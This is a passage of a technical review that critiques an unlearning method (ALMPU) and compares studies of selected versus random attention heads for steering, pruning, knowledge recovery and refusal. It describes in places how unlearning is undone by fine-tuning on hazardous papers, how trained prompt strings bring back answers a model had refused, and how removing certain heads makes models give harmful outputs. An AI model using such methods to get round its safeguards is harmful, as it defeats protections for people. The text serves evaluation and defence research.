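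Some of the gaps marked with daggers are less certain than others. With 24 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would exceed its margin by chance even if all the placements were equally good. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, raises the margin to 5.7 points before fine-tuning and 6.1 after 25 texts. Five gaps still exceed the margin: those over the random 75% and the full set before fine-tuning, and those over the random 25%, the early layers and the late layers after 25 texts. The 4.5-point lead over a random half of the heads no longer does.

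A more sensitive analysis is possible, because every model answered the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question as a general practice. If two models tend to get the same questions right, much of the uncertainty in the difference between their scores cancels out. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' answers would cut the margin after 25 texts from 3.9 to 2.7 points. The lead over the middle layers would then exceed the margin, while those over all layers and over a random 75% would not. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to several models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. Both analyses need each model's answers to individual questions, which Tian and Zhou do not report.

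Related questions would widen the margin of error. Li and colleagues generated the WMDP-Bio questions from the papers in the forget set, so several questions may depend on the same paper, and a model may lose or recover the ability to answer them together. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

These margins don't account for differences between training runs, because Tian and Zhou report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Relearning can be abrupt, with RMU losing 14 points of UE between 10 and 15 texts, so the outcome of fine-tuning may depend heavily on which texts they happened to draw. Tuning also matters. RMU's UE before any fine-tuning was 66% for Fan and colleagues, 68.8% for Li and colleagues and 70.9% for Tian and Zhou, a spread nearly as large as the gap between the selected heads and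 the full set. All 24 gaps use the same result for the selected heads, so if chance raised that result by 2 points, every gap is 2 points too large.

### How much comes from perturbing and how much from choosing

ALMPU's lead over RMU reflects both the effect of perturbing any heads at all and the effect of choosing particular ones. Plain RMU has a UE of 38.2% after 20 texts and 37.9% after 30, so it must be about 38% after 25. Perturbing the selected heads raises UE to 53.4%, a gain of 15.4 points. Perturbing a random quarter of one layer's heads gains 7.1 points, and perturbing all of them gains 16.8.

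The share of the 15.4 points that comes from choosing heads therefore depends on $K$, the unreported number of heads that ALMPU selected. The table shows the split for each value of $K$ that would match the size of one of the random sets.

| If $K$ were | Matching random set | Gain from perturbing | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 50% | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| 24 | 75% | 14.2 | 1.2 |

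The choice of heads would account for more than half of the gain with eight selected heads, but less than a tenth with 24. After 50 texts, the selected heads gain only 6.1 points in total, compared with 2.1, 4.0 and 4.2 for the random sets and 7.0 for the full set, which uses all of the layer's heads.

Other experiments confirm that perturbations can help without selecting heads. GA-MP perturbs every layer, and after 10 texts its UE is 47.0%, against 39.2% for gradient ascent alone. It also starts 3.7 points lower, and ALMPU likewise starts lower when it perturbs many heads. Fan and colleagues perturbed a model's weights during unlearning with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains the model to forget even under the worst small change to its weights. SAM raised NPO's UE after 20 texts from 57% to 70%, and random noise in place of the worst-case change raised it to 65%.

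SAM helped RMU much less, raising its UE after 20 texts from 39% to 42%, whereas ALMPU leads RMU by 16.4 points after the same number of texts. These results come from different papers, but they suggest that perturbing head outputs may protect RMU better than perturbing weights does. The ablations don't test whether the perturbations need training. A run with random noise on the selected heads would show how much the training adds.

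### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

The random heads are not matched to the selected heads in number, and may not be matched in location. The figures for the selected heads are identical in both ablation tables, so they presumably come from one model, but Tian and Zhou are inconsistent about whether that model's selected heads are all in RMU's layer. If the selected heads come from several layers, the comparison with random heads changes both the layers and how the heads are chosen, and either change could produce the gap.

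Readers can also misread the full row, which covers the 32 heads in one layer, not all 1,024 in the model. The row for all layers covers the whole model. After 25 texts, UE is 54.8% when a single layer is perturbed and 50.8% when every layer is, a gap at the edge of the sampling error. Perturbing more of the network thus brought no visible benefit, although Tian and Zhou present protection across several layers as one of ALMPU's strengths.

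Each random row gives one result, with no measure of how much random sets vary. There are more than 10 million ways to draw 8 heads from 32, and some draws may do much better than others. A useful control would be to repeat the draw perhaps 20 times and check where the selected heads' result falls among the random ones.

The rise from the 25% row to the 75% row does not show whether a few heads matter more than the rest. Resistance would rise if every head contributed equally, but also if only a few contributed, because a larger random set would contain more of those few. Perturbing every head except the selected ones would distinguish the two cases, since resistance should collapse if the selected heads are special and stay high if they are not. Tian and Zhou did not run this test or try the heads with the lowest scores.

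The rows may also differ in the total size of the perturbations. ALMPU penalises this size but does not fix it, so a run with more heads can end up with a larger total. The full set's lower initial UE might then come from a stronger perturbation rather than from which heads were perturbed. Fixing the total across rows would remove this explanation.

Tian and Zhou also do not test retained ability. They report no MMLU score for ALMPU or for any ablation, so a high UE could partly reflect general damage to the model. A damaged model might also be slower to relearn from 25 papers, which would look like resistance. Fan and colleagues did measure retained ability for their own method. Adding SAM left RMU's accuracy on MMLU at 57%, so perturbation during unlearning need not harm a model. In their test on the Harry Potter books, however, a perturbation ten times larger cut the score for retained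 knowledge from 35.5 to 23.9. It is unknown where ALMPU falls between these outcomes, and the answer could differ from row to row.

### The heat map and the layer results

Tian and Zhou also present a heat map of the sensitivity scores as evidence that the processing of harmful knowledge is concentrated. Each cell shows one head's normalised score. High scores cluster in layers 5 to 9, and a few heads stand out.

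They describe the map as covering all the heads in Zephyr-7B. The horizontal axis spans the 32 heads of a layer, but the marks on the layer axis run only from 0 to 14, less than half of the model's 32 layers. It is unclear whether they scored the upper layers and omitted them or never scored them, but either way the map cannot show that sensitivity is low there. They also do not explain the normalisation. If they normalised the scores within each layer, the colours could not be used to compare layers.

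Another of Tian and Zhou's analyses gives a reason to look at the layers for which the heat map shows no scores. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. For the untouched model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio spikes in blocks 17 to 22, which they call "knowledge-rich". Hazardous knowledge therefore becomes most readable in layers without scores. Heads in layers 5 to 9 could still be important, since early heads may gather information that later layers turn into an answer.

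If the heads in layers 5 to 9 are the important ones, perturbing the layers that contain them should work well. Tian and Zhou never define "early", "middle" and "late", so it is unclear whether it did. Dividing all 32 layers into thirds would put layers 5 to 9 in the early band. That band has a low initial UE, and after fine-tuning it falls behind the selected heads by 6.2 and 4.4 points. The heat map and the ablation would then be hard to reconcile, unless perturbing about 350 heads at once did enough harm to cancel the benefit of including the right ones.

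If the three bands divide only the 15 layers marked on the heat map, the middle band is exactly layers 5 to 9. It is the best of the three after fine-tuning, which fits the heat map. But the selected heads lead it by only 1.9, 3.6 and 3.0 points, all within the sampling error. Under this division, most of the benefit would come from perturbing the right layers, and the test could not detect any further benefit from choosing heads within them.

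RMU's design supports the second definition. Perturbations after layer 7 do not affect the weight update, so the late-layer row should match plain RMU unless the finished model keeps those perturbations. It does match, with late-layer UEs of 69.4%, 41.5% and 36.4% all within sampling error of RMU's 70.9%, roughly 38% and 36.1%. A middle band that began at layer 11 should also have matched plain RMU, but the middle row is about 12 points higher after 25 texts. The middle band therefore probably includes some layers at or before layer 7.

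If perturbations in the late layers never influenced training, those layers' poor result shows that the method cannot use late heads, but it is not evidence about whether those heads process hazardous knowledge. A fair test of late heads would have to move RMU's loss to a later layer.

Tian and Zhou misdescribe the early layers as weaker overall "across all metrics". Early layers start lower than middle and late layers, but after 25 texts their UE is 47.2%, compared with 41.5% for late layers, a gap larger than the sampling error. After 50 texts, they are still ahead of late layers by 1.4 points.

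### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

ALMPU's main motivation is that attackers can undo unlearning by fine-tuning on harmless text unrelated to the forget set. When Tian and Zhou tested this kind of attack with Wikitext, ALMPU showed no advantage over plain RMU. The table gives UE in percent by the number of Wikitext samples.

| Samples | RMU | NPO | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.1 | 58.2 | 69.5 |
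| 50 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 70.0 | 42.6 | 69.2 |
| 200 | 69.2 | 40.3 | 68.6 |
| 500 | 68.5 | 39.8 | 68.1 |

RMU is ahead at four of the five sizes, by at most 0.8 points. Tian and Zhou describe the two methods as similarly robust. RMU loses only 2.4 points of its initial UE even after 500 samples, so there is almost no loss for the perturbations to prevent.

Wikitext is a weak attack on both methods because both used it as retain data. Fan and colleagues attacked NPO with three other unrelated sources: news articles, school mathematics problems and film reviews. With 60 samples from each, the version trained with SAM kept a higher UE than plain NPO in all three cases. Attacking ALMPU with the same sources could show whether its perturbations help against harmless text that was not used in unlearning.

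Tian and Zhou did not repeat the head and layer ablations with Wikitext. Every difference they report between selected heads and other choices therefore comes from fine-tuning on the forget set, an attack that requires the attacker to have hazardous papers already.

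## Selected and random heads compared on tasks other than unlearning

Tian and Zhou took their method of choosing heads from research on making models more truthful or better at reasoning, not from research on unlearning. Several teams have compared selected heads with random ones by adding vectors to the heads' outputs. The advantage of the selected heads depends heavily on how each team computed the vectors.

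### Steering a model towards true answers

LoFiT builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted the model LLaMA-7B to give truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many of the probes by which ITI scores heads did no better than chance, while the best, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48, and added this vector to each one's output while the model wrote its answer:

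$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The direction $\theta$ points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model gains little by always declining to comment. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without intervention, 35.4% when they shifted every head, and 42.3% when they shifted only the selected heads, with each intervention at its best strength. Using a random direction in place of $\theta$ gave 31.2%. The direction clearly mattered, and shifting a few heads worked better than shifting all of them. However, these comparisons did not include a few randomly chosen heads, which might also have worked better than all heads.

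### LoFiT's comparison of five ways to choose heads

Yin and colleagues chose 3% of a model's heads in five ways and trained offset vectors for each set. One set was random. They chose the others by the size of LoFiT's scaling factors, by ITI's probes on single heads, by a probe on each whole layer, and by the size of offset vectors trained on all heads at once.

They tested the sets of heads on three tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model had to rank the true answer above several false ones. In MQuAKE, it had to imagine a changed fact and answer a two-step question that depends on it. In CLUTRR, it had to identify how two characters in a short story are related. The table gives accuracy in percent. A dagger marks a lead over random heads that exceeds the 95% margin of error from sampling questions, which is 4 to 5 points when calculated with the formulas applied earlier to ALMPU.

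| Model and task | No change | Random | Layer probe | Offset size | Head probe | LoFiT | LoFiT's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 31.5 | 55.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 5.3 † |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 23.3 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 60.2 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 46.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 11.5 † |
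| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 18.9 | 71.9 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 54.3 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 25.4 | 67.1 | 74.1 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 9.1 † |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 90.7 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.7 | −1.0 |
| Average | 38.5 | 69.4 | 67.2 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 3.9 |

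LoFiT's heads lead in eight of the nine rows. If neither set were better, they would lead in eight or more rows only about 2% of the time, so the advantage is probably real. More than half of the total lead comes from two rows, TruthfulQA on Llama 2-7B and MQuAKE on Llama 2-13B, and the other seven average about 2 points. On CLUTRR, the choice of heads made almost no difference.

Most of the benefit came from training offsets rather than from selecting heads. Random heads raised average accuracy by 31.0 points over the unchanged models, which is 89% of the 34.9-point gain from LoFiT's heads.

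Some scoring methods did worse than random selection. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B, heads chosen by the layer probe reached only 31.5%, barely above the unchanged model, while random heads reached 54.3%. *REAL* (2025), a later paper on steering, cites LoFiT for the view that the choice of heads is critical, and warns that a wrong choice may severely degrade performance. The table supports this for heads chosen by a bad score, but much less for heads chosen at random.

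Yin and colleagues also tried drawing equal numbers of random heads from every layer, and drawing more from layers that seemed important. They report, without giving figures, that both worked worse than drawing random heads from the whole model. This makes it less likely that LoFiT's heads did well only because they were in good layers. A stricter control would be to draw the same number of random heads from each layer as LoFiT selected there.

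The LoFiT column matches the paper's main results, which average two random seeds. Yin and colleagues do not state how many random sets of heads they tried, so it is unclear how much the random column would change with another draw. A single unlucky set could account for much of an 11-point gap.

The table does not include all heads either. The closest comparison is with RED, which trains both scaling factors and offsets throughout the model. LoFiT, using 10% of the heads, averaged 75.2% accuracy over the three models, and RED averaged 74.7%. Selection thus greatly reduced the number of trained parameters without lowering accuracy or clearly improving it.

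### Heads selected for a different task

To test whether high-scoring heads are simply influential on every kind of text, Yin and colleagues trained offsets for one task on heads selected for another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, accuracy fell significantly in all three models, by as much as 10 points on TruthfulQA. With Llama 2-13B, some of these heads did worse than random ones. Using heads selected for CLUTRR was not necessary for that task, possibly because models learn it easily.

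This is better evidence for selection than the comparison with random heads, because the borrowed heads also had high scores. For ALMPU, the equivalent experiment would be to perturb heads selected on harmless biology papers and check whether the model relearns hazardous biology faster.

The heads for different tasks overlap mildly, but more than they would by chance. Two random sets of 32 heads from a model with 1,024 would share one head on average. Some heads seem useful for several tasks.

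For every task, the selected heads clustered in neighbouring layers, and in the two Llama models the position of the cluster changed with the task. The cluster in layers 5 to 9 on ALMPU's heat map is therefore typical of LoFiT's scores. It is not evidence that a model handles hazardous biology in fewer places than it handles family relationships.

### Wang and Veitch's test of ITI

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared selected and random heads for ITI in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. They selected 16 heads by probe accuracy, drew 16 random heads, repeated the draw 16 times, and computed ITI's vectors for every set. The selected heads scored far higher ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

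Wang and Veitch suspected that ITI's vectors put random heads at a disadvantage, because ITI uses the same activations to rank the heads and to compute the vectors. If a head's outputs on true and false answers barely differ, the difference between their averages is mostly noise. Adding that noise won't make the model truthful, even if some other vector at the same head would. A fair test therefore has to use the best edit for each head.

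To find it, they paired truthful and untruthful answers to the same questions. They then trained edits with IPO, a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, up to a set margin. At layer $l$, the edit adds this to the residual stream:

$$\langle a^l, o^l \rangle \sum_{h \in T} W^l_h\, b^l_h$$

Here $o^l$ is the joined output of all the layer's heads, $W^l_h$ is the slice of the output projection for head $h$, and $T$ is the chosen set of heads. Both $a^l$ and $b^l_h$ are learned during training. $b^l_h$ replaces ITI's vector, and the inner product $\langle a^l, o^l \rangle$ adjusts the strength of $b^l_h$ at each token.

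With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as the same training with no restriction on heads. But the random sets of heads that had failed with ITI's vectors often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five matched the unrestricted training, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If that proportion held for the whole model, about 200 of its 1,024 heads would each be sufficient alone, though a sample of 24 makes this a rough estimate.

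This is less surprising because the restriction to chosen heads applies only to $b^l_h$, which determines what the edit writes. The vector $a^l$ can still take input from all 32 heads in the layer. A single-head edit can therefore use information from the whole layer, and need the chosen head's slice of the projection only to write to the residual stream. Edits to the selected heads had the same access, so the comparison is fair, but it concerns a more flexible edit than a fixed vector.

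LoFiT's offsets fall between the two kinds of edit that Wang and Veitch tried, because they are trained but stay the same for every token. The results also fall in between, as random heads achieved almost nothing with ITI's vectors, most of the gain with LoFiT's offsets, and often all of it with the trained edits of adjustable strength. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in models and measures. ALMPU's perturbations are also trained and stay the same for every token, so if the pattern holds, selecting heads should help ALMPU modestly.

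The only difference Wang and Veitch still found with trained edits was that heads with accurate probes did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, where the model just ranks the answers it is given. Yin and colleagues' TruthfulQA results and all of ALMPU's WMDP-Bio results also come from multiple-choice questions. An advantage for selected heads on such questions might disappear when a model writes its own answers.

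### What a successful edit proves

To support a claim about which part of a model handles a behaviour, many researchers edit that part and show that the behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a study of MLP layers, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to edit. It also does not show that edits succeed more often where the evidence for localisation is stronger.

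Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak and a strong sense of localisation. In the weak sense, a behaviour is localised in a component if some edit there can change it, so any successful edit trivially proves localisation. In the strong sense, the component must be the only one responsible, or at least a necessary one. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require the strong sense, because otherwise the behaviour could change while those heads stayed the same. There may be useful senses in between, but Wang and Veitch see none that a component could meet if it were no better than a random one.

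Their own result also has limits. They write that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", but training can give a head a role it never had. A model might normally rely on a few heads to judge truth, even if an editor could get the same effect by changing many others. The success of random heads undermines the evidence for localisation that edits seemed to provide, but it does not prove that judging truth is spread across the model.

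Tian and Zhou claim that a few heads do most of the processing of harmful knowledge. This claim requires something near the strong sense, but a good result from perturbing the selected heads establishes only the weak one. Any further support has to come from the gap between selected and random heads, and even a large gap would show only that the selected heads are better places for this intervention.

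### Comparisons from 2026

Random heads again did poorly in *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026), which steered models on mathematics problems using vectors computed from averages, as ITI does. *COMPASS* scored each head by how strongly its vector would push the model's first word towards words that tend to begin correct answers. Steering the highest-scoring heads improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, by an average of 16 points across three models, while steering random heads gave no reliable benefit.

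Intervening on the heads chosen by ITI's probes lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the harder problems of MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%. Dutta and colleagues explain that many heads carry information about whether an answer will be correct, but few influence the output. *LocUS* (2026) also found that probe accuracy was high across many heads and layers, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a few heads.

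The large gap in *COMPASS* does not show that the selected heads do the mathematical reasoning. Llama's correct answers mostly began with "To", as in "To find the total". Steering made the model begin this way, and it then wrote out a short derivation instead of guessing. The heads may have controlled only how the answer began, while the rest of the network did the mathematics.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tests steering every head except the selected ones, a comparison that Tian and Zhou left out. It steers models that receive conflicting instructions, and selects heads by how strongly their outputs directly affect the model's next word. Steering a random half of all heads worked substantially worse than steering the selected heads in every setting, and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the unselected heads was worse still, and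 in some settings worse than no steering. Selecting heads by output times gradient, which LoFiT's scaling factors approximate after one plain gradient step, worked about as well as using the original score.

The comparison closest in subject to unlearning comes from *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), which describes Soteria, a method for reducing harmful answers in many languages. Using Soteria's selected heads reduced harmful answers much more than using random heads did. The study calls the effect of random heads marginal. That fits Qwen, whose harmful-answer rate on one test fell from 0.24 to 0.21 in widely used languages. It fits Llama less well, since random heads cut its rate from 0.42 to 0.32 in those languages and from 0.44 to 0.29 in languages with less training data.

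A comparison can also tell us little about head selection because the intervention itself does not work. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model with 22 heads on number puzzles, then tried to steer it towards correct solutions. Selected heads had no consistent advantage over random ones, but neither set consistently helped. In the best cases, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3 or 4 others.

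Two other studies used stronger controls than any in the work on LoFiT or ALMPU. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 heads in a model that processes images and text. It compared each set with 20 random sets that matched it in the number of heads per layer and, in two settings, with 250 such sets. Ranking the selected set among 250 random ones can give a $p$-value as low as 0.004. *ObserverBench* (2026) paired each of eight selected heads with a control head from the same layer that shared its keys and values and had a similar output size. It compared the two groups on prompts not used in the selection. Both studies measured the effect of removing heads, but the same matching would work for perturbations.

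### From adding an ability to removing one

LoFiT and ITI select heads where a small addition helps a model do something, while unlearning has to remove an ability and keep it from returning. Having many usable heads makes steering easier, because changing any one of them can be enough, but it makes unlearning harder. If any of 200 heads could bring hazardous knowledge back to the output, protecting 32 of them would leave 168 that still could.

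The case for applying LoFiT's result to ALMPU is still stronger than this contrast suggests. ALMPU trains its perturbations to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text, much as LoFiT trains its offsets to learn a task. The heads where an offset helps most could therefore be those where a simulated attack is strongest, and training against a strong attack may make the model more robust.

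But a real attacker does not have to add vectors at those heads. Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights anywhere in the model, and Wang and Veitch's results with random heads suggest that it would work through other parts of the model. Defending the selected heads is worthwhile only if it also protects against changes elsewhere, which no experiment with LoFiT or ITI has tested.

The benefit of selecting heads may also depend on the task. Yin and colleagues also tested LoFiT on commonsense questions, science questions and mathematics, where it trailed LoRA by 1.3 points on both Llama models. LoRA trains small additions to the attention weights of every layer. Yin and colleagues suggest that these tasks draw on memorised knowledge of the world, for which changing more parameters helps more than localisation. WMDP-Bio also depends heavily on memorised knowledge.

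Unlearning must also preserve what the model can do outside the forget set, and LoFiT's results on this are encouraging but incomplete. After Yin and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2-7B on TruthfulQA, its MMLU score was 40.5% with LoFiT and 35.4% with RED, which intervenes throughout the model, compared with 40.3% before training. They did not repeat this test with random heads, so the benefit may come from changing few heads, regardless of which ones.

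## What removing heads shows about where knowledge and refusal sit

Removing a head can show whether the model normally depends on it, whereas steering it shows what it can do under intervention. If a few heads did most of the processing of hazardous knowledge, as Tian and Zhou claim, removing them should destroy that knowledge and leave most other abilities intact. Nobody appears to have published this test for hazardous biology. The closest experiments concern programming ability, memorised text, single facts and refusals.

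### Pruning by the ratio of forget to retain importance

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, made models worse at programming by deleting neurons, a technique they call selective pruning. By a neuron they mean either one number in the middle of an MLP or one element of a head's output vector, just before the output projection. Their usual measure of a neuron's importance on a dataset $D$ is the average size of its activation $z_n$:

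$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|$$

They delete the neurons with the highest ratio of importance on the forget set to importance on the retain set, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

A neuron that is twice as active on code as on ordinary text scores about 2, however large its output. ALMPU's score is not divided by a baseline like this, so it cannot discount heads that help with every kind of biology paper.

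Pochinkov and Schoots used computer code as the forget set and general text, with most of the code filtered out, as the retain set. In an appendix, they compared deleting single neurons with deleting whole heads, scoring each head by the mean or median importance of its neurons. The table gives the largest gap over 20 pruning steps, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. A prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's ten most likely, and the accuracy figures exclude the 50 most common tokens.

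| Deleted units | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 65.6 | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Attention neurons | 37.6 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Whole heads | 15.1 | 15.1 | 18.9 |

Removing whole heads separated the two abilities at most about half as well as removing single attention neurons. One likely reason is that a head contains dozens of neurons, some of which matter for code and others for ordinary text, so deleting the head removes both. ALMPU also selects whole heads, so its selection may be too coarse.

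The figures may be unreliable. OPT and Galactica have identical values in two of the three rows, which suggests a copying error, although the Pythia column shows the same ordering. The appendix also describes the ratio for heads in reverse, as retain importance over forget importance. If the ratio was actually computed that way, the low figures for heads mean little.

These numbers also can't be compared with those in the main text, which come from 50 steps and count only the model's first choice as correct. In the main-text results, MLP neurons separated the abilities much better than attention neurons in OPT (59.6 against 28.4 points), but no better in Pythia (46.2 against 46.6). Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made the MLP neurons in OPT more specialised. Pythia was the only language model in the comparison trained without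 dropout.

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned random neurons as a control, but they show those results only in graphs. When they reversed the task, making the model forget general text and keep code, some ways of scoring attention units did worse than random pruning. They did not test whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability.

### Removing heads that ordinary text doesn't need

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) compare removing selected heads with removing random ones. They trained an on-off gate for each head to switch off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting general text, then checked whether the model could still recite passages memorised from its training data. In the test shown here, the model sees 32 tokens of a passage and must reproduce the next 32 exactly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text,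 so lower is better. The random figures are averages over five draws, each removing as many heads as the trained gates did.

| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Perplexity, intact model | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
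| Passages recited, intact model | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passages recited, chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Passages recited, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

Removing random heads suppressed recitation about as well as removing selected ones, but it also ruined the model, which is enough to stop recitation by itself. A random control is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of what the model can still do, which Tian and Zhou's ablation tables lack.

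Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is distributed across the heads, because gates trained on two benchmarks removed different sets of heads and removing either set suppressed memorisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the heads common to both sets could account for much of the effect. In GPT-2 XL, the sets contained 729 and 558 of the 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 339. The paper doesn't report how many heads the two sets shared.

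Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. A model that gets each token right 93% of the time, independently, reproduces a 32-token passage exactly only about 10% of the time. The 91.5% fall in GPT-2 XL could thus come from a small loss of accuracy per token, with most of the content still in the model. Hazardous knowledge is harder to disrupt, since a model can answer a question about a virus without reciting any paper.

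### Heads that bring back an old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for the heads responsible when a supposedly overwritten fact returns. They replaced facts in three models using ROME and MEMIT, which edit a model's MLP weights. The edited models gave the new answer to a plain question but often returned to the old one when the prompt began with certain text. In one example, the edit changed Tim Cook's employer to the BBC, and the prompt repeated the word "Apple" before asking who employs him.

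To find the heads involved, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token, which gives the probability the model would assign to the old answer from that output alone. The heads with high probabilities were mostly in later layers. The researchers set every head above 0.1 to zero and measured the model's actual probabilities, in percent, on prompts that had brought the old answer back.

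| Model | Edit | Old answer, before → after removal | New answer, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0 → 37.3 | 13.8 → 22.2 |

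The heads contribute to the old answer, since removing them lowered its probability by 16 to 25 points. But the old answer stayed more likely than the new one in all six cases, so other parts of the model must also support it.

Xie and colleagues then looked inside the heads. Singular value decomposition splits a head's slice of the output projection, $W$, into a sum of simple parts, so that for an input $x$ the head writes

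$$Wx = \sum_i \left(\sigma_i\, v_i^\top x\right) u_i$$

to the residual stream. Each $u_i$ is a fixed direction, and the number in brackets sets how much of it the head adds. Removing the 5% of directions that most favoured the old answer lowered its probability in LLaMA3-8B, edited with ROME, from 61.4% to 52.8%. Removing 10% lowered it to 48.6%.

They repeated this analysis on unlearning, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used gradient ascent to make the model forget 50 subjects, one at a time, and kept questions that it then declined to answer. For each question, they trained a string of text that made the model give the original answer when added to the prompt. This left 50 examples covering 26 subjects. They then removed directions within heads rather than whole heads. Removing the top 5% of directions in the heads with the highest values cut the original answer's probability from 54.0%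 to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% cut it to 29.0%.

Neither experiment removed random heads or random directions for comparison. Xie and colleagues chose heads and directions because they push the output towards the old answer, so removing them should lower that answer's probability. To show that the answer depends on these heads in particular, they would need to compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing other heads in the same layers whose outputs are about as large.

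In the editing experiment, the heads may also have copied the old answer from the prompt. Of the three types of prompt, one repeated that answer, another asked whether it was correct, and the third opened with its Wikipedia summary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work distinguishing heads that draw on the context from those that draw on the model's memory. Xie and colleagues report no test that would separate the two. Their unlearning experiment is better evidence of surviving knowledge, unless the trained strings contained hints of the answer.

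### Heads that govern refusal

In every unlearning example in that experiment, the model first refused to answer. The added text brought the answer back, so the knowledge was probably still there. An experiment on heads can therefore find either the components that control whether a model answers or those that supply the answer, and the two are easy to confuse.

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* found that a few heads matter greatly for refusing harmful requests, and that models fine-tuned from the same base model share some of these heads. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) drew a similar conclusion for models that also process images, and its experiments included an equal number of random heads as a control. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some heads suppress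 refusal, and that removing a small share of heads made harmful outputs less common.

If removing a head makes a model give a harmful answer that it previously refused to give, the information must come from the components that remain. The removed head controlled whether the model gave the information but was not needed to supply it. Removing a head that the knowledge depends on should instead leave the model as willing to answer as before but make its answer wrong.

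Tian and Zhou's label for ALMPU's selected heads, "safety heads", doesn't fit how they chose them. The biology papers they used contain no requests for the model to refuse, so there is no particular reason to expect a head that triggers refusals to score high. WMDP-Bio wouldn't reveal such a role either, because it doesn't measure whether the model would decline to answer in conversation.

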